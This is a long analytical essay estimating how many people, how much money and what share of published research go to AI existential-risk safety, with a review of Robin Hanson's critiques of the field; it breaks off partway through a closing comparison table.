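An estimate of 1,000 to 2,500 people working mainly on existential risk from AI seems reasonable for late 2026, and the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range. Subtracting the people better classified as working on AI ethics from McAleese's total gives the lower figure of about 1,000. Doubling his count of technical researchers and adding a further year of growth at 40% gives about 2,400. A broader count that includes support staff, trainees and people working on several kinds of AI catastrophe can easily reach a few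 thousand.

### Academics who help without meaning to

A much larger group of academics with no particular interest in existential risk might also contribute. Estimates in 2020 usually put the field at around 100 people or fewer. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that these estimates missed a great deal of useful work by such academics. His numbers are now out of date, but people still disagree about the argument.

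Leech first argued that some work on capabilities (what AI systems can do) is also work on short-term safety. For example, making an image classifier robust to noise makes it both safer and more useful. Some work on the safety of present systems may in turn help with much more powerful ones. Leech needed only some of this work to carry over, since academia is so large that even a small overlap could amount to a lot of research.

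To estimate how much, he made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities. He started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that was relevant:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech then assumed that this academic work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

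With made-up values of 90,000 academics, C at 90%, S at 2%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 people. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 117 direct workers. That would have roughly matched the existing field, since a review of the research published in 2019 had covered about 110 researchers. But SL appears in both terms, so the result is proportional to it. If SL is 1%, the 117 become 12, and if work on present systems is useless for the long-term problem, the academic contribution is zero.

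Leech concluded that academics contributed at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as the organisations and independent researchers that effective altruists usually counted. To be conservative, he left out industry, academics outside computer science, and the university centres already known for work on existential risk. He warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs, because the range was so wide. As a check, he listed nine lines of academic work that had proved relevant, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. He did not think this made the field less of a priority, since it remained tiny compared with the investment in capabilities.

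Of the people in the field who replied below the essay, the most sceptical thought that making advanced AI safe probably required focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would not help much with the core problems. He gave the essay about a 30% chance of being roughly right, and guessed that the organisations usually counted did 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the made-up numbers above and 110 direct researchers, that would raise the discount from 80% to about 92%. He also pointed out that Leech had found nine academic contributions over two decades, and had himself judged two pieces of work from within the field in 2019 alone to be more important.

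Another respondent accepted that the different kinds of research overlapped but doubted that this was much evidence about neglect. They pointed out that a branch of academia studies animals, and some of its findings bear on whether farmed animals suffer, but this doesn't show that farmed animals are well looked after. Someone else expected the academic contribution to shrink relative to the size of AI research, because a growing discipline branches into more topics and a smaller share of them will happen to be relevant to the problem.

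The list of nine examples is stronger evidence against the high estimate than the formula is for it, because the examples are real research that people can examine, while the formula depends on a proportion that nobody has measured. The examples show that SL is above zero, but they give little reason to think that tens of thousands of academics were doing as much for long-term safety as the hundred or so people who were trying to. Leech did not claim to have searched systematically, though, and a proper review might have found many more examples. He later reviewed his own essay and judged that its numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

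The model still affected later headcounts. Hilton adapted it for one of his three estimates of the number of technical researchers. It gave an average of 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848, while a public database of people in the field gave 196 and McAleese's first list gave 267. The geometric mean of the three was about 310. The same method gave about 110 for governance and strategy, for a total of roughly 400. This agrees with McAleese's 2022 total, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because McAleese's list was one of Hilton's inputs and the adapted academic model raised the result.

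Leech also predicted that academics would start working on the problem deliberately, and his critics mostly agreed, though one expected industry to matter more. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research has begun to gain ground after most academics dismissed it as fringe for years. Academics who take it up as their main work should be counted in full.

### Researchers and advocates

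A total for the whole field can hide shortages within it. Someone at the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, counted the people working on AI governance in the United States and sorted them by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while communications directors and government relations staff counted as advocates. Managers were split according to what their staff did. The result was 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

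The count left out government employees, technical researchers and most professors. It also left out the group's own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the field's large funders had refused to support them. Including these ten would lower the ratio to 3.1 to one. Some researchers also talk to politicians, and if all of them spent a tenth of their time doing so and were half as effective as professionals, the ratio would still be nearly three to one.

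The count's author had an obvious stake in the result and did not publish the list of names. But McAleese's figures show a similar imbalance. The organisations he classified under advocacy had 79 of the 489 non-technical staff worldwide, or about one in six.

The argument for moving people from research to advocacy is that policy research changes nothing until somebody persuades a government or a company to act on it, so each piece of research is worth more when there are more people to use it. The author gives the example of a surveyor, who is very useful to a building crew of a thousand but in a crew of two would be more useful as a builder. If about 56 advocates cannot use the work of 200 researchers, one more researcher adds little.

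This argument assumes that the field already knows what to ask for. If nobody knows which rules would reduce the risk, more advocates could push for the wrong ones, and a bad law is hard to replace. Researchers can also influence policy directly, for example by taking jobs in government, and the count excludes them once they do. Still, one more advocate would increase the number of advocates in the US by 1.8%, while one more researcher would increase the number of researchers there by 0.5%. The 1/R rule behind this comparison is a poor guide to politics, but with more than three researchers for every advocate, the next person who could do either job well should probably become an advocate.

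Technical researchers are also spread unevenly across topics. In McAleese's 2025 list, about 120 people work at organisations classified under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and 100 at organisations that test what models can do. Only 11 are at organisations classified under AI control, which tries to prevent a system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. Eight are at active organisations for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. McAleese's method exaggerates these differences because it gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count towards interpretability, whatever they work on.

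Whether a small speciality is neglected depends partly on whether other work could replace it. A shortage of researchers on one method of supervising AI systems may not matter if another method would do instead. But if safety requires both good goals and reliable behaviour in new conditions, a shortage in either could make progress in the other useless. Neglect also depends on who else would pay for the work. A commenter on Leech's essay, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, found that companies already had strong commercial reasons to make such systems robust. He thought effective altruists were spending too much on such problems and too little on theory that no company needed.

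The field's training programmes will probably preserve the imbalance between research and advocacy, because they mostly produce researchers. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the field has far more aspiring researchers than places for them, even though it is short of advocates.

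## Money and published research

Money for AI safety has recently grown much faster than the number of people who work on it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By about September 2026 it was on course to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August alone.

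### Who pays for AI safety

Ten other funders appear in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose compiler warns that the numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1,000M | its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | guess from its announcements |
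| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | middle of its announced range |
| Six smaller funders | about $30M | about $50M | mostly estimates |

The total is about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice, because funders also give to each other, but the compiler doubts that this changes the general picture.

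Not all of this money funds work on existential risk. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic funds work on the welfare of AI systems. Without these two funders, the 2026 total would still be about $1.4 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on a company whose products its grantees may want to criticise.

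Commitments are also larger than a year's spending because grants can cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. If the average grant lasted two years, half of the $1.8 billion would pay for work after the first year.

Governments and AI companies add to this total, but the companies mostly keep their safety budgets secret, so a rough estimate has to start from staff numbers. McAleese's 2025 count includes 125 people at the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four AI companies, about 500 people in total. If each costs between $500,000 and $2 million a year, including computing power, these employers spend another $250 million to $1 billion. The cost per person is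 a guess, and the companies claim to have more safety staff than Glass.ai found. In total, AI safety probably receives between $2 billion and $3 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's forecast is the most reliable part of that estimate.

The field looks much less neglected when measured by funding than by number of workers. On 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a budget of $1.8 billion a year gives a neglectedness score of about 3.5, while a workforce of 1,000 to 2,500 gives between 5 and 6. The difference of about two points means the field is roughly ten times as crowded by budget as by headcount. The table is based on $100,000 per worker, but $1.8 billion divided among 2,500 people is $720,000 each. If returns to money are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an extra dollar in 2026 does about 28% as much good as one in 2025.

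Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It is trying to recruit, so it has a reason to say this, but its conduct fits the claim. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so a researcher without a grant could still honestly say that money is short.

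The field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, though less than it did. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic total in 2025 and is forecast to supply about 56% in 2026. Its own donors are also becoming more varied. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than $200 million of the year's funding, across all its causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started. A group that Coefficient Giving turns down now has more funders to ask, but the field could still lose much of its income if Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds about funding it.

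### One dollar for every four hundred

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Comparing philanthropic funding for AI safety with this sum gives

$1.8 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.25%,

or about $1 for every $400. With the highest estimate above, $3 billion from all sources, it would be $1 for every $240.

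Either figure makes safety look tiny, but the ratio does not compare safety research with research on making AI more capable. Most of the $725 billion buys data centres, which means land, buildings, chips and electrical equipment. Many of the machines will run search engines, advertising and other companies' software, or answer customers' questions with existing AI models. If, for illustration, 5% of the capital spending paid for computers used in AI research, that would be about $36 billion and the ratio would be 1 to 20, before adding the companies' research salaries.

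The two kinds of work also need different things. A theorist who studies the shutdown problem needs a salary and an office, but has no use for a share of a data centre. Similarly, a city spends far more on building roads than on studying why cars crash, but we cannot tell from that difference whether it has enough people studying crashes.

The ratio also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The same four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, which gives a ratio of about 0.12%, so the ratio doubled in a year. If the companies cancelled half their data centres, it would double again with no new researchers. Showing that safety is neglected compared with capabilities requires the cost of capabilities research, which the companies' capital budgets do not give.

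### Safety's share of AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, had also estimated 2%. Although AI safety output grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, its share stayed about the same because the rest of AI research was growing too.

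The definition behind these figures is very broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work to make AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. Analysts used this definition to label a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were relevant. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and used the classifier to sort all the English-language AI articles in its database.

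The roughly 7,500 safety articles published each year covered much more than existential risk. A professor who works on robustness would count as a safety author, and so would someone who removes bias from a hiring system. If the 400 people in the existential risk field in 2022 had written all the articles, each would have produced about 19 a year, so most authors must have been working on something else.

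ETO's rules are also too narrow in one respect. They normally exclude research agendas, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES*, and make it harder for public-policy research to qualify. An article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count, because ETO considers the harm too indirect.

Two newer studies used narrower definitions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, separating work on misaligned or very advanced systems from work on fairness, explanation and ordinary reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. *Whose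 Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and society. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook AI ethics, which was at 6.0%.

These shares are higher than ETO's 2%, despite the narrower definitions, because they come from leading conferences and more recent years. The two studies have similar results, but both used DeepSeek models and similar lists of topics, so they could share the same mistakes. Silva repeated the work on a sample with another developer's model. The two models' classifications matched closely on which papers to keep for a second look (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but less closely on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper (a kappa of 0.46).

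Most of the safety papers are not obviously about catastrophe. Silva, who argues that the field ignores harm to Black communities, found that 72% of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming, control of untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva concludes that the catastrophes the field warns about in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

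Silva's count of 28 papers leaves out related work, because each paper is assigned only one main topic. Another 113 papers deal with scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems on tasks that people can't easily check, and 37 deal with agent foundations. Adding them to the 28 gives 178. Some researchers also study interpretability because they hope to catch an AI system that is hiding its goals, but their abstracts may not mention this. The Forum post found 101 papers on the same four topics as Silva's 28. That is 4.3% of its safety papers, compared with 1.3% of Silva's, so the result depends heavily on the sample and the classifier.

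Existential risk therefore accounts for between 0.04% and 3% of the papers at Silva's conferences. Better software would not narrow the range much, because classifying a paper depends on its authors' motives, which they often don't state. The Forum post discusses rating each paper's relevance to existential risk, but reports that language models judged it poorly and that even people could contradict one another. Both studies also exclude preprints, workshop papers and blog posts.

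### New authors from outside the field

The Forum post also counts the safety papers that name a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder in their affiliations or acknowledgements. There were five out of nine (56%) in 2019 and 150 out of 954 (16%) in 2026. The post estimates that this count missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would make little difference to these percentages.

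One reading is that other computer scientists have taken up the field's problems, as Leech predicted in 2020, and that the field is less neglected than its own staff lists suggest. Another is that companies now sell chatbots, so stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers has become an ordinary engineering problem that the classifier counts as safety. Both are probably true. The many papers on red-teaming and alignment training fit the second reading, because anyone selling a chatbot faces those problems. Eight years of conferences produced nine papers on control, which suggests that outsiders have been slower to take up problems that matter mainly if AI systems might turn against people.

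Philanthropic money has played a modest part in this growth. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, and the next most frequently named philanthropic funder appears in 10. The work Coefficient Giving funds may often appear outside the main conferences, or in papers whose acknowledgements the search missed.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

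If safety researchers mostly work with and cite each other, a high citation count could come from a small group. Roytburg and Miller looked for such a group in co-authorship. They collected 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author based on all their papers.

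Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, compared with about 51% expected from random pairing in two groups of this size. Some of this large separation comes from the method. Scores are based on people's papers, so two people who have only published together get identical scores, whatever they think of the other camp. Roytburg and Miller reshuffled the labels among the authors and showed that the pattern was not due to chance, but reshuffling does not remove the effect of shared papers.

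The study also found that about 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. The published percentages, 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, are almost exactly consistent with a network of only two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to safety or ethics.

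Their other measures show a smaller gap. Chains of five or fewer collaborations connected 23.6% of pairs of authors within safety, 15.0% within ethics and 16.9% across the two fields. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author, although 21.5% of cross-field pairs would have been connected if the field labels had been assigned at random.

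Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields extremely fragile because a few well-connected authors carry most of them, but this dependence seems to be a feature of the whole network rather than of relations between safety and ethics in particular. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and removing the 200 best-connected people reduced that share to 50.8%. The drop was almost the same, from 86.4% to 47.5%, when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels. When they rewired the collaborations at random, the share fell from 77.0% to 18.3%.

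References between AI safety and AI ethics papers are also scarce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field, including safety preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found that 60% of safety papers never referred to AI ethics and 75% of ethics papers never referred to AI safety. A language model classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging substantively with the other field. Human checkers at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement rose after they read its reasons and revised some of their scores, so the final agreement partly reflects the model's influence on them.

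These figures are hard to interpret because the study does not compare them with figures for other fields. Researchers writing about image classifiers have little reason to discuss workers' rights, and chemists in two neighbouring branches might ignore each other's work just as thoroughly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find that open hostility was rare. Researchers tried to discredit the other side in only 32 papers, 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers. If many ethics researchers despise existential risk research, most do not say so in conference papers.

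### What citations can show

AI safety research looks well regarded, judging by its citations. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. At that ratio, a field with 2% of the papers would receive about 3.5% of the citations.

A small share of AI safety papers receives most of the citations. ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024 list 11,829 articles with at least one American author, cited 48.1 times on average. The 1,643 articles among the most cited averaged 235.3 citations, so 14% of the articles received about 68% of the citations. A typical author has written none of these, and the other 86% averaged about 18 citations each.

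Famous AI safety papers often come from companies. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the major American universities it tracks. Some of these papers are probably cited because they help other people build products. An engineer can cite a method for training chatbots on human preferences without believing that AI could end humanity's control over its future, or even knowing that the method's inventors worried about this.

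A group can also reach a high citation average entirely by citing itself. If 100 researchers each wrote two papers a year, and each paper cited 15 others from the group, their papers would average 15 citations, nearly the same as the average AI article, even if no outsider read them. ETO's 45,000 articles are too numerous and varied to come from such a group, so their citation rate does reflect wide interest in robustness, explanation and similar topics. But the much smaller set of papers on existential risk could have a very different rate with little effect on ETO's average.

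A better test would count citations from inside and outside the field separately. *Whose fairness?* (2026) did this for 692 papers on bias in AI, comparing citations from other papers in the set with citations from anywhere. The two counts ranked topics in almost the same order. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* suggests a similar exercise for the papers it covers as future work, including a check on whether authors at safety organisations cite independent authors. Checking how often independent authors cite papers from safety organisations would reveal more about the field's standing.

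## Numerous compared with whom

A field of 1,100 people is small compared with almost any profession, but it looks much bigger compared with the few people who study other distant dangers. When Hanson complained in 2019 that AI risk took up too much of the serious thinking about the future, he was objecting mainly to its share of that thinking, not to the number of researchers.

### Experts and fans

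When AI Impacts asked Hanson how many people should work on AI risk, he had little objection to the number of researchers. He said a dozen could be fine to keep asking whether the time for serious work had come. He thought 100 people were probably enough to think abstractly about what might go wrong, then added, "Even 10 people might be enough." He could also justify 100 academics on different grounds, because people worried about AI had taken decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, in directions others had not explored.

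Robin Hanson guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people think about the future in their spare time, and he complained that far too many of them had settled on AI risk, about which they could do very little. He contrasted "the 100 experts" with "the 100,000 fans" and said the fans should explore other futures. He imagined a book with twenty chapters on different scenarios, only one of them about AI risk. In his own book *The Age of Em*, he tried to describe one of the others, a world run by emulations of human brains.

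If there were 100,000 fans, today's 1,100 researchers would be about 1% of them. Even if all the researchers quit, the share of attention that AI risk receives would hardly change, so Hanson's argument is a poor reason to hire fewer researchers.

Hanson's limit of 100 applies only to abstract thinking about future problems, which he distinguished from work on actual systems that go wrong. He expected nearly all the effort to go eventually into the second kind. McAleese's 2025 count includes only eight people at active organisations for agent foundations, the most abstract technical speciality. An unknown number of the 489 non-technical staff also spend their time on hypothetical scenarios, so the number of people doing abstract work may well exceed 100, but not by a factor of eleven.

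Asya Bergal, one of the two interviewers, told Hanson that many of the people they had talked to agreed that AI risk took up too much attention. AI Impacts later corrected this in the transcript, explaining that the interviewees had not said it and that Bergal had been thinking of private conversations.

### How Hanson would divide the effort

Hanson's rule is to write down the possible scenarios, estimate how likely each is, and divide effort among them in proportion to probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. If p is a scenario's probability and w is the weight for how extreme it is, then

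share of effort = (p × w) ÷ (the sum of p × w over all scenarios).

Suppose 1,000 people study the future. They give AI catastrophe a 5% chance and other scenarios the remaining 95%, and each of the other scenarios has a weight of 1. If AI catastrophe also has a weight of 1, it gets 50 people. If it has a weight of 4, its share is 20 out of 115, or about 174 people. The table repeats the calculation for a higher weight and a higher probability. All the numbers are invented.

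| Weight for AI catastrophe | People, if its probability is 5% | People, if its probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 300 |
| 4 | 174 | 632 |
| 20 | 513 | 896 |

The rule can therefore justify giving AI a twentieth of the effort or nearly all of it. Hanson wanted to keep the weight small, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until people have explored it. He also doubted that AI was much worse than other futures. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he saw no guarantee that our descendants would keep ours even if they were all human. Robert Long, the other interviewer, raised the usual objection that AI is the only identified danger that could plausibly destroy all value. Hanson called this hyperbole, because anything that killed everyone would also destroy whatever value comes from humanity.

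Hanson's caution about the weight, w, made more sense in 2019 than it does now. People have since explored AI scenarios at great length, and under his own rule they may then adjust the effort. A better reason to doubt the rule is that it leaves out whether effort helps. With logarithmic returns, people should go to each problem in proportion to its k, which combines scale and solvability. Hanson's rule gives the same answer only if every scenario is equally solvable, or if w includes solvability as well as consequences. He mentioned leverage, the chance to influence what happens, but thought it too uncertain to justify moving much effort.

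The rule also sets only the share of people working on each topic, leaving the total open. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people already work on AI when AI's fair share is 174. Moving 326 of them to other topics would bring AI's share down to 17.4%. So would recruiting another 1,875 people to study those topics. Hanson leaned towards recruitment, saying that the world needs more futurists.

### Is it still a century away?

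Hanson favored waiting because he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away and to arrive gradually. He compared building a field for AI risk in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. If people waited, he argued, they would know more about the problem and have more money to spend on it. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, thought Hanson's long timeline explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk.

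The gradual view mattered because it made a surprise unlikely. Hanson asked whether progress was "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on one huge breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% a year, or almost 10% over twenty years, and early work makes sense. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 200 years, give or take 10%, and the chance over the next twenty is close to zero. Hanson thought innovation in general, including AI, looked more like the second case.

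Hanson's forecast looks less plausible now than when he made it. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which seems to contain his most recent published estimate, dates from when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. In it he put his median at roughly 2150, said he was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. In 1983 some dramatic demonstrations had persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school and spent nine years in AI research. He concluded that such demonstrations appear every decade and that people are bad at judging how far there is to go.

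Other people's estimates are now much shorter than Hanson's. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Even Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, endorses an estimate of five to ten years for human-level AI in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), though he rejects the idea that it will arrive this decade.

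That estimate came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who has since shortened it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029. In 2019 Hanson had said that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost there. Although Hassabis runs an AI company and acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, he is the kind of witness Hanson said he would trust.

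None of this proves Hanson wrong, because forecasts are opinions and he had already offered an explanation for a wave of excitement. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) shows how quickly opinions can swing. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Hanson could reasonably describe the new agents as one more impressive demonstration.

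His explanation fits the recent record less well, though, because it implies that people usually expect too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) had all expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Todd's figures cover a short period and don't measure the distance to human-level AI, but they make it hard to dismiss the shorter estimates as hype.

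### Gradual but fast

Hanson's other premise has held up better. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, describes a future in which AI develops like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers selling similar systems that improve slowly and replace people task by task. If the AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stops collecting passengers, the firm notices and replaces it. An AI that seized control of a company would be staging a kind of coup, and people already have ways to deal with coups. Liability insurance would cover an AI that lost control of a car.

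The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which presents AI as transformative but ordinary, like electricity or the internet. Narayanan still held this view in July 2026, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) he limited it to the period "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Alexander expects capable AI much sooner than Hanson did, but he also thinks businesses could take years to adopt it. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do most knowledge work to actually doing half of it in less than ten years.

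But gradual progress can also be fast. Hanson accepted that people should start building a field when the time left is about as long as the field will take to build. The existential risk field took about two decades to reach its present size, and most of the forecasts above leave between two and 25 years. By his own test, the work is now too early only if his date of 2150 is roughly right.

Hanson also wanted researchers to wait for concrete systems with concrete faults, and in 2022 he remarked that no recent system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. *AI #189*, an October 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, lists new reports from OpenAI about misbehaviour by its own models. These reports don't describe a coup, but they give researchers the kind of material Hanson said was missing.

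Some people never accepted that only a sudden jump would justify early work. Hanson wrote that he was puzzled by experts who rejected the sudden scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, but still made the subject a priority. In a discussion of Hanson's 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, a reader replied that the common worry also includes many scenarios with a slow transition, which can still end in a permanent loss of control.

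*Beware Othering AIs*, Hanson's most recent post on the subject (Overcoming Bias, September 2026), argues that people who fear AI treat it as a natural barbarian, much as others once treated foreigners and slaves. Hanson thinks AI systems inherit human culture, as children do, and that guidance should eventually teach them to live among us. A reader objected that children cannot become unimaginably smarter than their parents. Unlike his 2019 argument, Hanson's new argument gives no date for human-level AI and would apply even if it arrived next year. But it can't show how many people should check whether the teaching has worked, and someone who shared Hanson's hopes might want a large number.

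Hanson has otherwise taken his own advice. Most of what he published in September and October 2026 concerns morality and cultural drift, which few others who study the future treat as a main danger.

### Crying wolf

Hanson also worried that if many fans gave loud warnings about AI too early, nobody would listen when the danger became real. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts had announced for fifty years that the time for space colonisation had come, and the public had learned to ignore them. He expected the same to happen with AI. People lose credibility when they say a danger will arrive soon and it doesn't, but not when they say only that it could.

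Hanson's example of a field without this problem was computer security, which has experts but no crowd of fans. The experts give careful warnings and are roughly right but, as Hanson admitted, most companies ignore them because of more urgent business. So in this example, having no fans is a disadvantage as well as a benefit. Hanson himself said that fans had helped bring AI risk money, attention and effort.

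The warning about crying wolf is hard to test before anyone knows whether the danger is real, but Hanson did get a related prediction wrong. Asked whether exaggerated warnings might damage effective altruism, he thought the movement was too obscure for anyone to blame. "They're nobody," he said. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who takes the safety side in these arguments, opponents of AI safety were attacking anyone connected with it, and effective altruism was their main target. He also thought concern about AI was spreading quickly despite the attacks, which would be surprising if early warnings had already exhausted the public's patience.

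### Who gets an answer

Hanson complains that critics like him are neglected. He debated Yudkowsky when the subject was new, but in 2019 he said that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition. He said they were eager to answer famous people who made careless remarks at conferences, but much less eager to answer people who had criticised them carefully for years. In 2022 he wrote that he no longer seemed to be part of the conversation, and that "Far more resources are available to support advocates than skeptics." His complaint closely resembles the researchers' own account of themselves as a small, ignored group.

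The record only partly supports Hanson. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* began as a comment on the interview and grew into an essay. Its author disagreed with almost everything Hanson said but highly recommended listening to him. Under *Linkpost*, a page that invited responses to Hanson's 2022 post, one reader felt little motivation to reply because Hanson was giving his own argument for safety rather than engaging with the arguments for risk. Hanson had admitted in the post that he had read only a small fraction of what others had written. The debate was available as an e-book, so outsiders could still find his side of it, as Hanania describes doing years later in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. But Hanson lacked a continuing exchange with the field's leading figures.

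Famous critics do get more attention. In 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate after some posts on social media. Pinker declined and sent arguments instead, and Alexander addressed four of them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. This fits Hanson's description of the field, but Pinker is also a persistent critic, and Alexander traces their disagreement back to 2019. It is also reasonable to answer famous people first, because their mistakes reach more readers.

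Hanson's criticism of how the field presents its case is stronger. Much of the argument about when AI will arrive is economic, so he asked why nobody had brought it to economists to criticise. Bergal replied that the models existed only vaguely in people's heads, and that some people thought they shouldn't publish a model predicting AI very soon. Hanson also suggested asking everyone worried about AI how many others were worried for the same reason. If most people thought their own reason was unusual, the field would agree on a conclusion without having a shared argument to offer outsiders. Forecasters have since published detailed models that economists can examine.

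### The same 1,100 people beside six other groups

The table holds the field at McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100. "Gap" marks a missing headcount.

| Comparison group | Headcount | 1,100 as a share | Other evidence of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic computer scientists working on AI | 84,000 to 103,000 (Leech, 2020) | 1.1% to 1.3% | |
| Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | over 11,000 (Glass.ai, 2026) | just under 10% | |
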